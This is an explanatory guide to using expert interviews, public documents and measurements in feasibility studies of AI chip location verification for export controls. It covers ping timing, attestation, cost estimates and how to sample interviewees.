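# Using expert interviews and industry knowledge in feasibility studies of AI chips and AI security

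## What these studies ask and who holds the answers

A feasibility study of AI chips or AI security examines whether engineers could build a proposed technical measure, whether it would work, what it would cost and how soon it could be ready. Some of these studies consider whether an AI company could prevent a foreign intelligence service from obtaining its models. Others concern the chips that train and run the models. For example, researchers have looked at whether an Nvidia data-centre chip already in use can prove which country it is in since at least 2024, and the US Congress has done so since 2025.

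The question comes from export controls. Nvidia, an American company, is the dominant designer of AI chips, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China. Some still reach China, as Nvidia's chief executive acknowledged to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). The restrictions are hard to enforce because, according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), neither exporters nor the Commerce Department had a reliable way of knowing who held a chip after export. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill of May 2025, would require AI chips for export to carry some means of location verification. *The Architecture of AI Leadership* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the first draft of the bill allowed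 180 days for this.

The method researchers discuss most is to time a chip's signed reply to a server at a known place, since a quick reply means the chip cannot be far away. Whether this would work on a given chip depends on facts that different people know. Nvidia's engineers know whether the chip contains a secret key that its owner cannot copy. The operator knows whether the chip's building has an outside network connection, which Nvidia may not know. A reseller knows who took delivery. If somebody has already found a way to fake the reply, a few security specialists may have heard of it, possibly under a contract that forbids them to talk.

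Even the phrase "already in use" leaves out a fact of this sort. Nvidia offers a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, for three generations of data-centre chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin), but its post introducing the service limits the cryptographic identity check to Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Yet *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) mentions a working, if rudimentary, prototype of location checks on the H100, which is a Hopper chip. Hopper's omission could reflect a hardware limit or a decision about which products to support, and an outsider can find only part of the answer in public documents. An unnamed Nvidia official told Reuters that Blackwell has more features for such checks and that the company was examining options for older chips, as reported in The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight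 chip smuggling*.

Four American research organisations produce much of the public work on such questions. RAND is a non-profit that does much of its research for the US government. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank on defence and security. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a smaller think tank that works only on AI. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) was an early study of the question above. The four organisations' readers are congressional staff who draft bills, officials at the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the companies that would have to build the technology.

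The conclusions of these studies depend heavily on the intended use. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), found that location verification was feasible at a "non-trivial cost" and would generate leads on smugglers, but had shortcomings that they thought others had neglected. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers chips that would help verify a treaty, where the potential violator is a state. Its list of drawbacks includes unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges. Both papers can be right, because a check that catches a careless reseller may be useless against an intelligence service. A finding that a check is feasible therefore means little unless the author specifies the adversary.

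### The main terms

Location verification by timed reply is one example of a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into an AI chip or its firmware that serves a security or policy purpose. CNAS gives the iPhone as an everyday comparison, because its hardware keeps unauthorised applications off the device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to network cards and switches. It also points out that a mechanism may need no new hardware if a software change can use security features already present. A software change is the practical route for chips already installed.

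Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip's internal controllers, and the manufacturer normally signs it. A firmware update that let an H100 respond quickly to a location server would have to come from Nvidia, because a chip that checks signatures rejects code Nvidia hasn't signed.

Attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity and of the software it is running. In Fleet Intelligence, as Nvidia describes it, a program on the server collects measurements from the chip, signed with credentials that trace back to Nvidia, and sends them to an Nvidia service. That service compares them with expected values that Nvidia generates alongside its firmware builds, then returns a pass or a fail. A separate service, defined in Nvidia's contract terms, reports whether a certificate is valid, revoked or unknown. A regulator who accepted a pass would therefore be trusting Nvidia at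 every step.

How well the chip guards its signing key is proprietary information, which a company keeps secret for commercial, legal or security reasons. Nvidia can inspect that protection, but a senator voting on a tracking mandate cannot. This is an information asymmetry, in which one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other cannot observe.

Researchers try to narrow the gap by asking people who know more. Expert elicitation is a structured way to obtain experts' judgements, usually with stated uncertainty, when data are missing. An analyst might ask ten hardware engineers separately for the chance that a well-equipped team could extract the key within six months, and for a range around each answer. Published work on chips often uses less structured methods. O'Gara and colleagues based their report on an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning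 and policy. An undated paper, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, names seven interviewees, all professors, and cautions that the text should not be taken as a statement of their views. They may know as much as anyone about locating a computer from its network delays, but nothing about their academic positions suggests that they know how Nvidia stores its keys.

### Who holds which facts

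The chip designer knows how the firmware signing works, where the keys are stored and which features the product literature leaves out. Outsiders have to guess at these things from that literature. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies on an Nvidia product brief when it says that H100s "appear to have" roll-back protection, whereas Nvidia's design team would know. Roll-back protection stops an owner from reinstalling old firmware. Without it, an owner who wanted to hide a chip could return it to a version that predates the location update. The paper judges the present form of this protection probably not secure enough.

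Cloud operators know how their networks are laid out, how often they service machines and when chips move between buildings. Several of the best objections to chip tracking concern these matters and have little to do with cryptography. CSIS notes that many data centres sit behind firewalls or have no outside connection at all, and that the largest operators rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip's failure to respond is weak evidence that it was smuggled. A study would need an estimate of how many legitimately held chips, as a share of the total, would miss a location check on an ordinary day. Operators have the data for this in their logs.

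Information held by operators occasionally becomes public. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an academic facility, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year. They argue from this that BIS could demand the return of randomly chosen chips for inspection without much disruption, since data centres already swap chips out. The argument is reasonable, though it extends one academic centre's experience to commercial operators with different contracts and many more chips. A maintenance manager at a commercial operator could confirm or refute it in a short conversation.

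Security practitioners test defences, investigate break-ins and guard data centres. They know which attacks happen outside research papers and which defences fail in use, for example because staff switch off an alarm that rings too often. Studies of whether a laboratory could protect its models from a state depend on them more than on anyone else, since companies seldom publish a full account of a theft. Chip studies also need them, because commercial hardware mechanisms, as CNAS observes, are not typically designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with the chip in hand. Someone who has tried to break a particular mechanism is best placed to judge how long it would hold out.

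Their knowledge also covers attacks that involve no mathematics. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the scheme included setting out dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers for inspectors to count, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Researchers who consulted only cryptographers could easily miss this kind of attack.

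Server makers and distributors know where chips go, but each knows only its own part of the route. Some customers buy from Nvidia directly. Others buy from server makers such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro, or from one of the many small resellers around the world that a few large distributors supply. Exporters must file shipment details electronically with the US government, but only BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can read those filings, not the public.

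There may be no record of where a chip goes after its first sale. CNAS (2025) recommended that BIS require notification of exports, re-exports and transfers of ownership. CSET went further in September 2026 and proposed that a single body should know the intended location of each chip, however often it changed hands. Neither proposal would make much sense if somebody already kept such a record. Interviewers should therefore expect that some of the facts a study needs are secret and that others have never been collected.

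### Why the holders keep quiet

Companies often have good reason to withhold answers, most obviously to protect trade secrets. CSIS estimates that designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million for one recent manufacturing generation and projects more than $700 million for the next. A rival who learned how the internal controllers work would get part of that design work for free. Engineers also sign confidentiality agreements, and a company may have promised a supplier not to describe components that it licenses. An engineer may therefore decline an interview even if they fully agree with the study.

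Operators owe confidentiality to their customers, who may not want competitors to learn where they train models or on how many chips. O'Gara and colleagues treat this as a problem in designing the mechanisms, which must not leak trade secrets or enable surveillance. Researchers face the same problem, because a detailed answer about network layout can reveal who the customers are.

Practitioners also withhold information for fear of helping attackers. A description of an unrepaired flaw in key storage is useful to a thief, and no responsible practitioner will give one to a stranger for publication. This concern is weaker for more general information. A sound design should remain secure even if the public knows how it works, provided the keys stay secret, and Nvidia has released the source code of its Fleet Intelligence program so that others can audit it. When a company cites security to avoid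 saying whether a feature exists, a researcher may fairly ask how the answer would help an attacker.

Firms also have a legal reason for caution. Under the US rules that Avellar and Grunewald describe, Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what happens after a resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. Firms must inquire when they see warning signs, and they may not deliberately stay ignorant. Even so, a company lawyer has good reason to stop a sales manager from speculating to a researcher about where last year's shipments ended up.

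Outsiders first suspect commercial motives. A chip maker that calls tracking easy makes a mandate more likely, and CSIS thought the firms worried less about the engineering cost than about foreign buyers seeing the chips as instruments of American regulation. That worry has some basis. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited claims by American experts that it could track users or allow remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Even a company whose chips have none could conclude that talking publicly about trackable chips loses sales.

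People may refuse to answer for honest or self-serving reasons, and the refusal looks the same either way, so it is weak evidence about the answer. Some companies also benefit from a finding that a technology is feasible. A start-up that sells location software, for example, gains from a mandate. CSIS wanted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to run an independent review partly to separate credible technology from start-ups' unproven claims.

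### Fact, forecast and official position

People who agree to talk may provide any of three kinds of evidence: factual knowledge, forecasts and official positions. Reports often merge these under a phrase such as "industry experts believe". Factual knowledge is about how things are now. For example, the claim "The H100 refuses older firmware" is true or false today, and a person with the chip and the right tools can check it. A forecast is about what somebody could build, or what an attacker could break, and nobody can check it yet. An official position is what an organisation has decided to state in public, usually after lawyers and executives have read the draft.

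Forecasts about the same mechanism can differ widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that timed-reply tracking would take two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) place it among measures that need about one year. CSIS objects to the bill's 180 days and cites two to three years for major changes to chip design and manufacture. The forecasts differ partly because forecasters have different changes in mind, and a firmware update to existing chips is a much smaller job than a new chip. Even an eminent expert's forecast is hard to use if it doesn't state which kind of change it assumes.

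A company's official position can change when its technology has not. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, noted that Huang was to appear before Congress the next day and cited Bloomberg's view that the plan was a departure from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Such an announcement is good evidence of what the company now intends, but much weaker evidence of what its chips could do a year earlier.

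Treating engineering judgements and lobbying positions as the same kind of evidence can suggest a disagreement that may not exist. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an account of private technical talks from a congressman who sponsored the bill under discussion. He said Nvidia representatives told him they could implement the bill's measures, which their trade association had publicly called "potentially infeasible". A study that reported "industry is divided" on this basis would be comparing a second-hand report of an engineering judgement with a lobbying position.

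One speaker can supply all three kinds within a page. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate committee, Huang (2026) said that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence, which an auditor could confirm by counting installations. He also judged that no company alone could stop smuggling. That is an informed opinion about what is achievable, but his company would carry the burden if the committee disagreed. His declaration that diversion "will not be tolerated" is a public commitment that an engineer cannot test.

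## What can be established without an insider

"Can anyone track Nvidia's chips?" is too broad a question for one expert or document to answer. An analyst should first break it into parts that can each be settled with one kind of evidence. Anyone can work out the parts that depend only on physics and look up some of the others in public documents. Someone who owns or rents the chip can measure a few more, and the manufacturer has to supply the answers to the rest.

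The table does this for the timed-reply method, usually called ping-based location verification. Researchers call the server that times the reply a landmark.

| Question | Where the answer comes from | How far an outsider can get |
|---|---|---|
| How far away can a chip be if its reply took a given time? | Physics | All the way |
| Does the chip hold a secret key of its own? | Public documents | All the way for some chips |
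| How long does the chip take to sign a reply? | Measurement | Nearly all the way, with a chip to test |
| How many landmarks does the system need, and where? | Measurement and published tests | Most of the way |
| What would the landmarks cost? | Public prices | Most of the way |
| How much work is the firmware? | The manufacturer | A rough guess |
| How well does the chip protect its key? | The manufacturer, and laboratories that test chips | Part of the way |

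Doing this before the first interview saves the expert's time for the bottom rows.

### The ping calculation

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. If a landmark sends a challenge and receives the chip's signed reply 12 ms later, the signal had at most 6 ms to travel each way. The chip is therefore no more than 1,800 km away, or about 1,200 km if the signal went by fibre.

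Some of those 12 ms were not travel, because the chip needed time to compute its signature. Most AI chips also cannot run the exchange themselves, as IAPS explains in its undated paper, so the server's ordinary processor has to relay the messages. If signing and relaying took 5 ms, the signal travelled for only 7 ms, or 3.5 ms each way. The true vacuum limit is then 1,050 km, and the fibre limit 700 km. In general,

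D = v × (T − s) / 2

where D is the greatest possible distance, v the signal's speed, T the round-trip time and s the time the chip spends on its reply. Every millisecond of s that the analyst fails to subtract adds 150 km to the vacuum limit.

An error of that size can change the conclusion. In its 2024 study, IAPS worked through an example using real delays between data centres. A ping between Tokyo and Osaka took 4.665 ms one way, which at fibre speed puts the Tokyo machine within 933 km of Osaka and therefore outside China. A ping between Shanghai and Osaka took 24.24 ms, for a limit of 4,848 km, so a chip that responded this slowly could be in China. But these were ordinary pings between servers, with no chip signing a response. An uncorrected 5 ms of signing would raise the Tokyo limit to about 1,430 km. Shanghai is roughly 1,370 km from Osaka, so the ping would no longer rule out Shanghai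 for a chip that was legally in Tokyo.

The time a chip takes to sign a reply affects the distance estimate, and Nvidia has no duty to publish it. However, anyone with the chip can measure it by putting a landmark in the same room and timing a few thousand replies. The shortest time is the one to subtract, rather than the average, because overestimating signing time makes the distance limit too small. If the analyst subtracts 5 ms from a 12 ms reply but the chip can sign in 2 ms, the true vacuum limit is 1,500 km, and a chip 1,400 km away would pass as being within 1,050 km. Leaving signing time out altogether is safer, since the limit is looser but still true. A laboratory can report the shortest time it saw on its own chips, but Nvidia is better placed to know whether other firmware or a different server would be faster.

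The assumed signal speed matters as much. No adversary can beat the vacuum limit, but it is often too loose to be useful. After trying it on real ping times, IAPS thought it might fail to clear legitimately placed chips in more than half of cases. The Tokyo machine is one such case, since its vacuum limit is about 1,400 km even with no signing delay. The fibre limit is tighter but holds only if the signal travelled by cable the whole way.

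The undated IAPS paper proposes an even tighter conversion from delay to distance. Landmarks would ping one another, and about 95% of the resulting observations would lie below a fitted curve of distance against delay. Each landmark would ping the chip repeatedly, typically 20 times, and keep the fastest result, because congestion can only add delay. The curve describes ordinary internet traffic well but is less reliable against someone who pays for an unusually direct line, so a study that claims accuracy "within 100 km" should state which conversion it used.

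A slow reply is very weak evidence that a chip is far away. According to IAPS, the average round-trip time between Seoul and Shanghai is about 356 ms, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. A chip's owner can also delay a reply on purpose. The method can therefore show that a chip is near a landmark in Japan, but not that a chip is in China.

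### What public documents can prove

Manuals and attestation documentation are the best place to learn which features a product supports. Customers will complain if a listed feature doesn't work, so a plain statement of support is fairly reliable. Intel's documentation for a service that checks attestations lists both the H100 and the newer B200 as supported (Intel, 2026). Since the H100 can attest, Fleet Intelligence's identity check must omit Hopper for some reason other than a complete lack of that capability.

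Documentation describes how a vendor intends a product to behave, but someone still has to check that it does. The security firm Census Labs tried H100 attestation on early-access Google Cloud machines and found that the core functions performed as expected. However, Alpay and Alpay (2026) point out in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* that a vendor's attestation does not show where a machine is.

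Sometimes a document can replace an interview. In 2024 IAPS listed the nature and location of the keys among the details still to be determined. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, later found part of the answer in Nvidia's public documents. He told AI Frontiers (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025) that, according to those documents, the secret key is "on-die", meaning on the chip itself. Finding an Nvidia engineer willing to confirm this could have taken an analyst weeks, and the document is better evidence because readers can look it up. A study that uses the point should cite the document by title, version and page rather than rely on Petrie's summary.

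Petrie's reading establishes only that the key is part of the chip and not a file on the server. His remark that the key is "difficult to remove" is his own assessment. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the embedded key as the one that would enable location tracking, but the key's presence doesn't show that Nvidia's current firmware will use it to respond to a landmark. Petrie also told AI Frontiers that the firmware update would not be much work, judging from his time as a firmware engineer at Intel a few years earlier. That is an informed opinion, but no Nvidia document supports it. A study that quotes him on both the key being part of the chip and the work needed for the update should tell the reader that only the first point comes from a document.

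Researchers can establish narrower facts from other public sources, such as driver code. Nvidia has published the source code of its main Linux driver modules since 2022, and this code shows which requests the server can make of the chip. For example, a researcher could check whether a landmark can insert a fresh random number into the message that the chip signs. Without that number, an old reply could pass for a new one. The driver code does not show what the chip does with a request. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), the firmware on commercial AI chips remains closed-source, so outsiders cannot read it to find out.

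A patent proves that a company had an idea by a certain date, but not that any product contains it, since companies patent many things they never build. Patents are most useful for preparing interviews, because an engineer who can't discuss an unpublished design may be able to discuss a published one.

Security bulletins list flaws that the vendor has acknowledged, with the affected versions and the fix. If the fix is new firmware, the bulletin also proves that the vendor can update that product after sale, which helps in judging whether older chips could gain a location check. The absence of a bulletin proves very little, because the vendor may not have found the flaw or may still be fixing it.

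Certification records come from accredited laboratories that test a product against a published standard. In the US government's programme for cryptographic modules, the record lists the exact hardware and firmware versions and a level for physical protection. This is some of the strongest public evidence about how a product protects its keys. However, it applies only to the listed versions, and a certificate for another component does not cover the one that would sign location replies.

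### What outsiders can measure

Researchers can learn a lot about undocumented hardware from a rented chip. Alpay and Alpay rented five Nvidia chips, with no special privileges and no vendor key, and timed how long each processor on a chip took to read different regions of memory. The delays revealed the internal layout. On the B200, the processors fell into two groups of 74, and reading memory on the other group's side took 30 clock cycles longer, which fits a package of two joined dies. The H200's processors also formed two groups, but those of the much older V100 did not.

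Researchers have also used the pattern of delays as a fingerprint. The pattern barely changed on one chip over six hours at full load, and it distinguished two chips every time. Those two were different models, though, and a check on smuggling has to distinguish one H100 from many thousands of others. Independent researchers have found limits to the guarantees of vendors' attestation once an adversary has physical possession of the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, therefore propose replacing stored keys with fingerprints, and report up to 100% success at recognising a chip again in small-scale tests. If that result held for large fleets, a feasibility study would depend much less on what the manufacturer discloses about its keys.

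The location measurements by Alpay and Alpay come close to a public trial of the network half of ping-based verification. Their first attempt, on a machine advertised as being in Sofia, used 30 reference points. The tightest limit was 3,168 km, which ruled out nine of eleven decoy locations but not Reykjavik. For the B200, they switched to RIPE Atlas, a public worldwide network of measurement probes, and 169 probes responded. They discarded one whose reply was impossibly fast for its registered position. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all eleven decoys.

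Most of that precision came from having a probe close by. The nearest probe had a round-trip time of 0.79 ms, which corresponds to 79 km in fibre. The V100 was in an area with fewer probes, where the same method was accurate only to within 270 km. A feasibility study could map the existing probes around likely smuggling routes and estimate the accuracy in each country without asking Nvidia.

In these trials, however, the server's network connection answered the probes and the chip signed nothing. The results apply to signed replies only if signing is very fast or takes a nearly constant time. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, gives the method's accuracy as about 50 miles (80 km), which is a round trip of 0.8 ms in fibre. If signing time varied unpredictably by 1 ms, the fibre limit would grow by 100 km, more than the claimed margin.

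The H100 prototype that Avellar and Grunewald mention is therefore important. Transformer reports a successful demonstration that used servers from Google Cloud Run, a service that rents out computing on demand, and the CAIS Action Fund refers to working prototypes. All three may mean the same demonstration, so an analyst shouldn't count them as independent confirmations. Frustratingly, none of them gives the distances, the signing time, the number of trials or how often a correctly placed chip failed. The test is decent evidence that an H100 can authenticate itself to a remote server while the server times the reply, but it is no evidence of accuracy or of how the system would fare against someone trying to cheat. A laboratory that rented an H100 with attestation switched on could repeat the test and publish the missing numbers.

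### Checking the cost estimate

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a landmark network would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million for firmware development. The network figure matches the product of the inputs that Transformer attributes to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which are 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each.

The inputs are harder to trace. Avellar and Grunewald credit both figures to the Institute's 2024 paper, but the version on the Institute's website has neither the 100 to 500 servers nor the $25,000. In that version, the Institute expects "several dozen landmarks at most" to suffice, and allows $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year for data-centre fees and maintenance. At those rates, 48 servers would cost $72,000 to $144,000 to install and $96,000 to $312,000 a year to run.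 Avellar and Grunewald's estimate of annual cost is between 8 and 130 times as high.

The $1 million figure has also changed meaning. In 2024, IAPS used it for the whole system, including several years of maintenance, and gave no separate figure for firmware. Avellar and Grunewald use it for firmware development alone. Citing both papers as agreeing on "under $1 million" would conflate two different estimates.

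The higher network figure may still be the better estimate. A budget of $25,000 per server could cover guards, spare machines and staff that the earlier calculation left out, but nobody can tell without seeing the working. The Institute could resolve this by publishing the working in a one-page spreadsheet.

Some inputs rest on opinion much more than others. The 2024 paper describes its server costs as "extremely tentative back-of-the-napkin calculations", but these are the easiest input to improve because cloud companies and data centres publish prices or will quote them. The H100 demonstration suggests that rented servers could work, which would avoid the need to buy 500 machines.

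Estimates of how many landmarks are needed rest partly on measurement and partly on judgement. The undated IAPS paper, which drew on interviews with seven professors, cites published tests that located machines to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. According to AI Frontiers, earlier research indicates that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide. If the United States alone took 450, 500 could hardly give the same precision everywhere. But a network meant to catch smuggling may not need the same precision everywhere. It needs precision near China's borders and can be sparse in South America, where even a loose limit on a machine's location excludes China. In both of the Institute's estimates, the number of landmarks such a network needs is the authors' judgement.

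The firmware figure is the closest to pure opinion. No published breakdown of hours or salaries supports it, and Avellar and Grunewald state that they assessed costs qualitatively. It also matters most to a legislator, because an error in it could mean that Nvidia misses a legal deadline. An error in the server count would hardly change the finding that the network is affordable, since even $12.5 million a year is trivial for Nvidia.

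### The questions left for insiders

The first question is whether Nvidia can update the chips it has already sold. In 2024 IAPS inferred from a presentation and an Nvidia white paper that security modules in existing chips "could likely" support location checks after a firmware update. Before Nvidia released its own location tool, TechInformed described it as software that customers install and that builds on the chips' existing confidential computing features, which protect data during processing. The H100, a Hopper chip, also has these features. An insider could explain whether the tool also needs new firmware, what stops it from running fully on Hopper chips, and which older generations lack something that no update can add.

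It is harder to ask how the keys are protected. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a location check requires only that a chip can reliably prove its identity, but stronger physical protection for the identity key would make the result much more trustworthy. Knowing that the key is on the die doesn't reveal how strong the present protection is. An interviewer could ask Nvidia's hardware security engineers what kind of attacker they designed the protection to resist, whether an outside laboratory has tested it, and whether the loss of one key would expose one chip or many. The engineers could answer the first question in general terms without describing the design.

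Two more questions follow from the calculations above. How quickly can the fastest supported chip sign a reply? How many months of engineering would the firmware take, including tests on every server model that must run it?

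## Choosing the experts

A firmware engineer at Nvidia and a professor who measures the internet are both experts on chip tracking, but they could answer mostly different questions. An analyst should therefore choose an interviewee for each question and look for a second person who can check the first one's answer.

| Question | Whom to ask first | Who could check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can Nvidia add location checks to Hopper and older chips? | A firmware engineer at Nvidia | A former Nvidia engineer who worked on that generation |
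| How many months would the firmware take? | A firmware engineer at Nvidia | Firmware engineers at rival chip makers |
| What kind of attacker could extract a chip's key? | A hardware security engineer at Nvidia | A security practitioner who has attacked similar chips |
| How many legally held chips would miss a check on an ordinary day? | A network manager at a cloud operator | A network manager at a competing operator |
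| Could an owner make a distant chip look close? | An academic who studies internet delays | A security practitioner |

### What each kind of expert offers

Nvidia's current engineers have the most up-to-date knowledge, but each works on a small part of the chip. Someone who writes drivers may know no more than an outsider about how the chip stores its key. The engineers also have a reason to overstate how hard a mandate would be to meet, because their pay often includes Nvidia shares and their teams would have to finish the work by a legal deadline. They may also have a reason to understate it. AI Frontiers suggests that location checks could ease worries about smuggling and so help American firms sell to countries where the risk is high.

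Former employees are often easier to approach, although confidentiality agreements usually still bind them. Their inside knowledge ends when they leave, and Nvidia releases a new generation of data-centre chips about every two years. An engineer who left in 2021 might be an excellent source on Ampere but would know its successor, Hopper, released in 2022, only as an unfinished design. Some former employees still hold shares, and others have joined a competitor or left after a quarrel.

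Engineers at AMD or Intel know how long it takes to write and test firmware for a complicated chip, although they cannot say how Nvidia stores its keys. Their knowledge stays useful for several years because working practices change more slowly than designs. Their employers might have to meet the same mandate, but would benefit if a study found Nvidia's chips insecure. James Petrie's opinion of the firmware work is this kind of evidence because it is based on his time at Intel, although his current employer campaigns for stricter control of AI. He may well be right, but a study would also need an estimate from someone who has recently shipped firmware for a data-centre chip.

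Cloud operators' knowledge can go out of date within months, whenever they refit a building or change a firewall. They would bear part of the cost of a mandate, since ordinary firewalls block the pings that location checks need and someone would have to reconfigure them. However, a large operator with a big compliance department might welcome a rule that smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

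Security practitioners' knowledge of particular attacks goes out of date fastest, because one patch can close a hole overnight. Those who win customers and reputation by finding weaknesses may be inclined to call an imperfect defence broken, while those who sell defences have an incentive to play down flaws.

Academic knowledge of network delays goes out of date most slowly. The oldest paper cited in the undated IAPS brief on location verification is from 2001, and it covers how to work out where an internet host is, which is still the problem that landmarks are meant to solve. Academics seldom make money from a finding, but they may favour a method they have built a career on.

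### The seven-professor brief

The same IAPS brief names the seven professors interviewed for it, so readers can compare their expertise with its claims. It cites papers by four of them. AbdelRahman Abdou of Carleton University co-wrote a method for verifying locations from internet delays, Katharina Kohls of Ruhr University Bochum co-wrote one for decentralised networks, and Zachary Weinberg of Carnegie Mellon worked on choosing landmarks efficiently. Ari Juels of Cornell, a cryptographer, co-wrote a method for showing where a file is stored. Of the other three, Yuval Shavitt of Tel Aviv University measures the structure of the internet, Yong Liu of New York University studies computer networks, and Nicolas Christin of Carnegie Mellon works on computer security.

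They make a strong panel on the network half of the problem. They could say where to put landmarks, how often to recalibrate them and how well the system would work if somebody took over a few. They could explain that a virtual private network doesn't help a smuggler because it adds delay, which makes a chip look further away. They could also test one of the brief's more debatable claims, that faking a short distance with privately leased fibre or satellite links would take significant resources and risk detection.

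But the brief also describes the inside of the chip. It places the signing certificates in "on-chip Trusted Platform Modules", which are standard components for storing keys, but cites no source. All ten papers in its reference list are about locating machines or files over a network. The brief also says the server's ordinary processor must not be able to copy the chip's credentials or use them from elsewhere, but does not establish whether current chips meet this condition. An Nvidia hardware engineer could settle both points. Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access might extract the keys. Assessing that risk also requires a chip maker or a laboratory that has tried to extract them. A cloud operator could have said whether customers would accept the firewall changes.

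The brief's disclaimer protects the professors, but it also makes their names weak evidence for any particular claim. Nobody outside the project can tell which professor supports the claim about leased fibre, whether another objected, or whether anyone asked them about key storage. Kohls's agreement with the accuracy figure for Europe would not be independent confirmation either, because the brief takes that figure from her own paper. IAPS could solve most of this by marking the claims that came from interviews and asking the professors to confirm them.

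### Finding the right people

Choosing people for what they know is called purposive sampling. It helps most when few people know the answer. *(I Can't Get No) Saturation* (van Rijnsoever, 2017) simulated 1,100 populations of 5,000 information sources and counted how many sources a researcher must consult to find every piece of information at least once. When there were 101 pieces of information and the average piece appeared in fewer than one source in ten, random selection generally took more than 1,000 sources. Selecting only sources that would each add something new took about 46, and selecting with full knowledge of what every source held took about 20.

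An analyst studying Nvidia's chips will rarely be in that last position, but can get much of the benefit from a ten-minute call before each interview. On the call, the analyst can ask which chip generations and which parts of the firmware the person worked on. Answering reveals no secrets, and the answers help screen out people whose job titles suggest more relevant experience than they have.

Outsiders often don't know who wrote a given piece of firmware, so they use snowball sampling, in which each interviewee suggests further names. This can skew the sample, because people tend to recommend colleagues they agree with. Suppose that engineers are evenly split on whether a thief could extract a chip's key within six months, and that each names two others, who share the namer's view 80% of the time. An analyst who starts with one engineer who thinks the key is safe and follows the chain for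 three rounds will speak to 15 people, of whom about ten, on average, will think the key is safe. Starting with an engineer who thinks the key is vulnerable would, on average, produce a majority of the same size for that view.

Research on chip tracking is a small field. The IAPS brief cites three earlier policy papers, one from IAPS and two from CNAS. Onni Aarne co-wrote the IAPS paper and one of the CNAS papers, and Tim Fist co-wrote both CNAS papers. Tao Burga, another CNAS co-author, was one of the experts AI Frontiers quoted on whether location checks would protect privacy. These collaborations are not improper, but an analyst who asked any of these authors for names could soon have a list of people who had worked together.

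An analyst who finds experts through referrals should start several referral chains in places that have little contact with one another, such as a chip maker, a cloud operator and a firm that tests hardware. The analyst should also ask every interviewee to name a competent person who disagrees with them, and keep a record of who recommended whom. If eight of 12 interviewees trace back to one think tank, the analyst should disclose that in the report.

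### How many interviews are enough

If a share p of eligible engineers know a fact, the chance that at least one of n independently chosen engineers knows it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one in five eligible engineers knows of a flaw in how a chip protects its key, ten interviews have an 89% chance of reaching an engineer who knows about it, and 14 have a 96% chance.

These figures assume that each interviewee's knowledge is independent of the others', but engineers who share an office usually hear of the same flaws. If the ten interviewees were five pairs of close colleagues, and both members of a pair always knew the same things, the analyst would in effect have five interviews and a 67% chance. If all ten came from two teams that shared everything internally, the chance would be only 36%.

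An engineer who knows of the flaw may not mention it. Van Rijnsoever notes that interviewees may have strategic reasons to withhold information. If only half of the engineers who know of the flaw would mention it, p falls from 20% to 10%, and ten interviews have a 65% chance of revealing it. Getting back to 89% would take 21 interviews.

A careful analyst will want to hear about the flaw from two people, in case the first is mistaken or has a motive to invent it. If one engineer in five knows about the flaw and is willing to talk, ten interviews have a 62% chance of including at least two such people, and 18 have a 90% chance. Few studies of chip security manage 18 interviews with hardware engineers, so it is worth spending time on choosing whom to interview.

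Sometimes only one team has the answer. The formula is then falsely reassuring, because p is zero for everyone outside that team and a hundred interviews with them would be no better than one. Van Rijnsoever recommends treating such a source as a separate group that the study must include. Nvidia's key-storage team is probably one such source. If its members decline to be interviewed, the honest course is to leave the question open rather than interview more professors instead.

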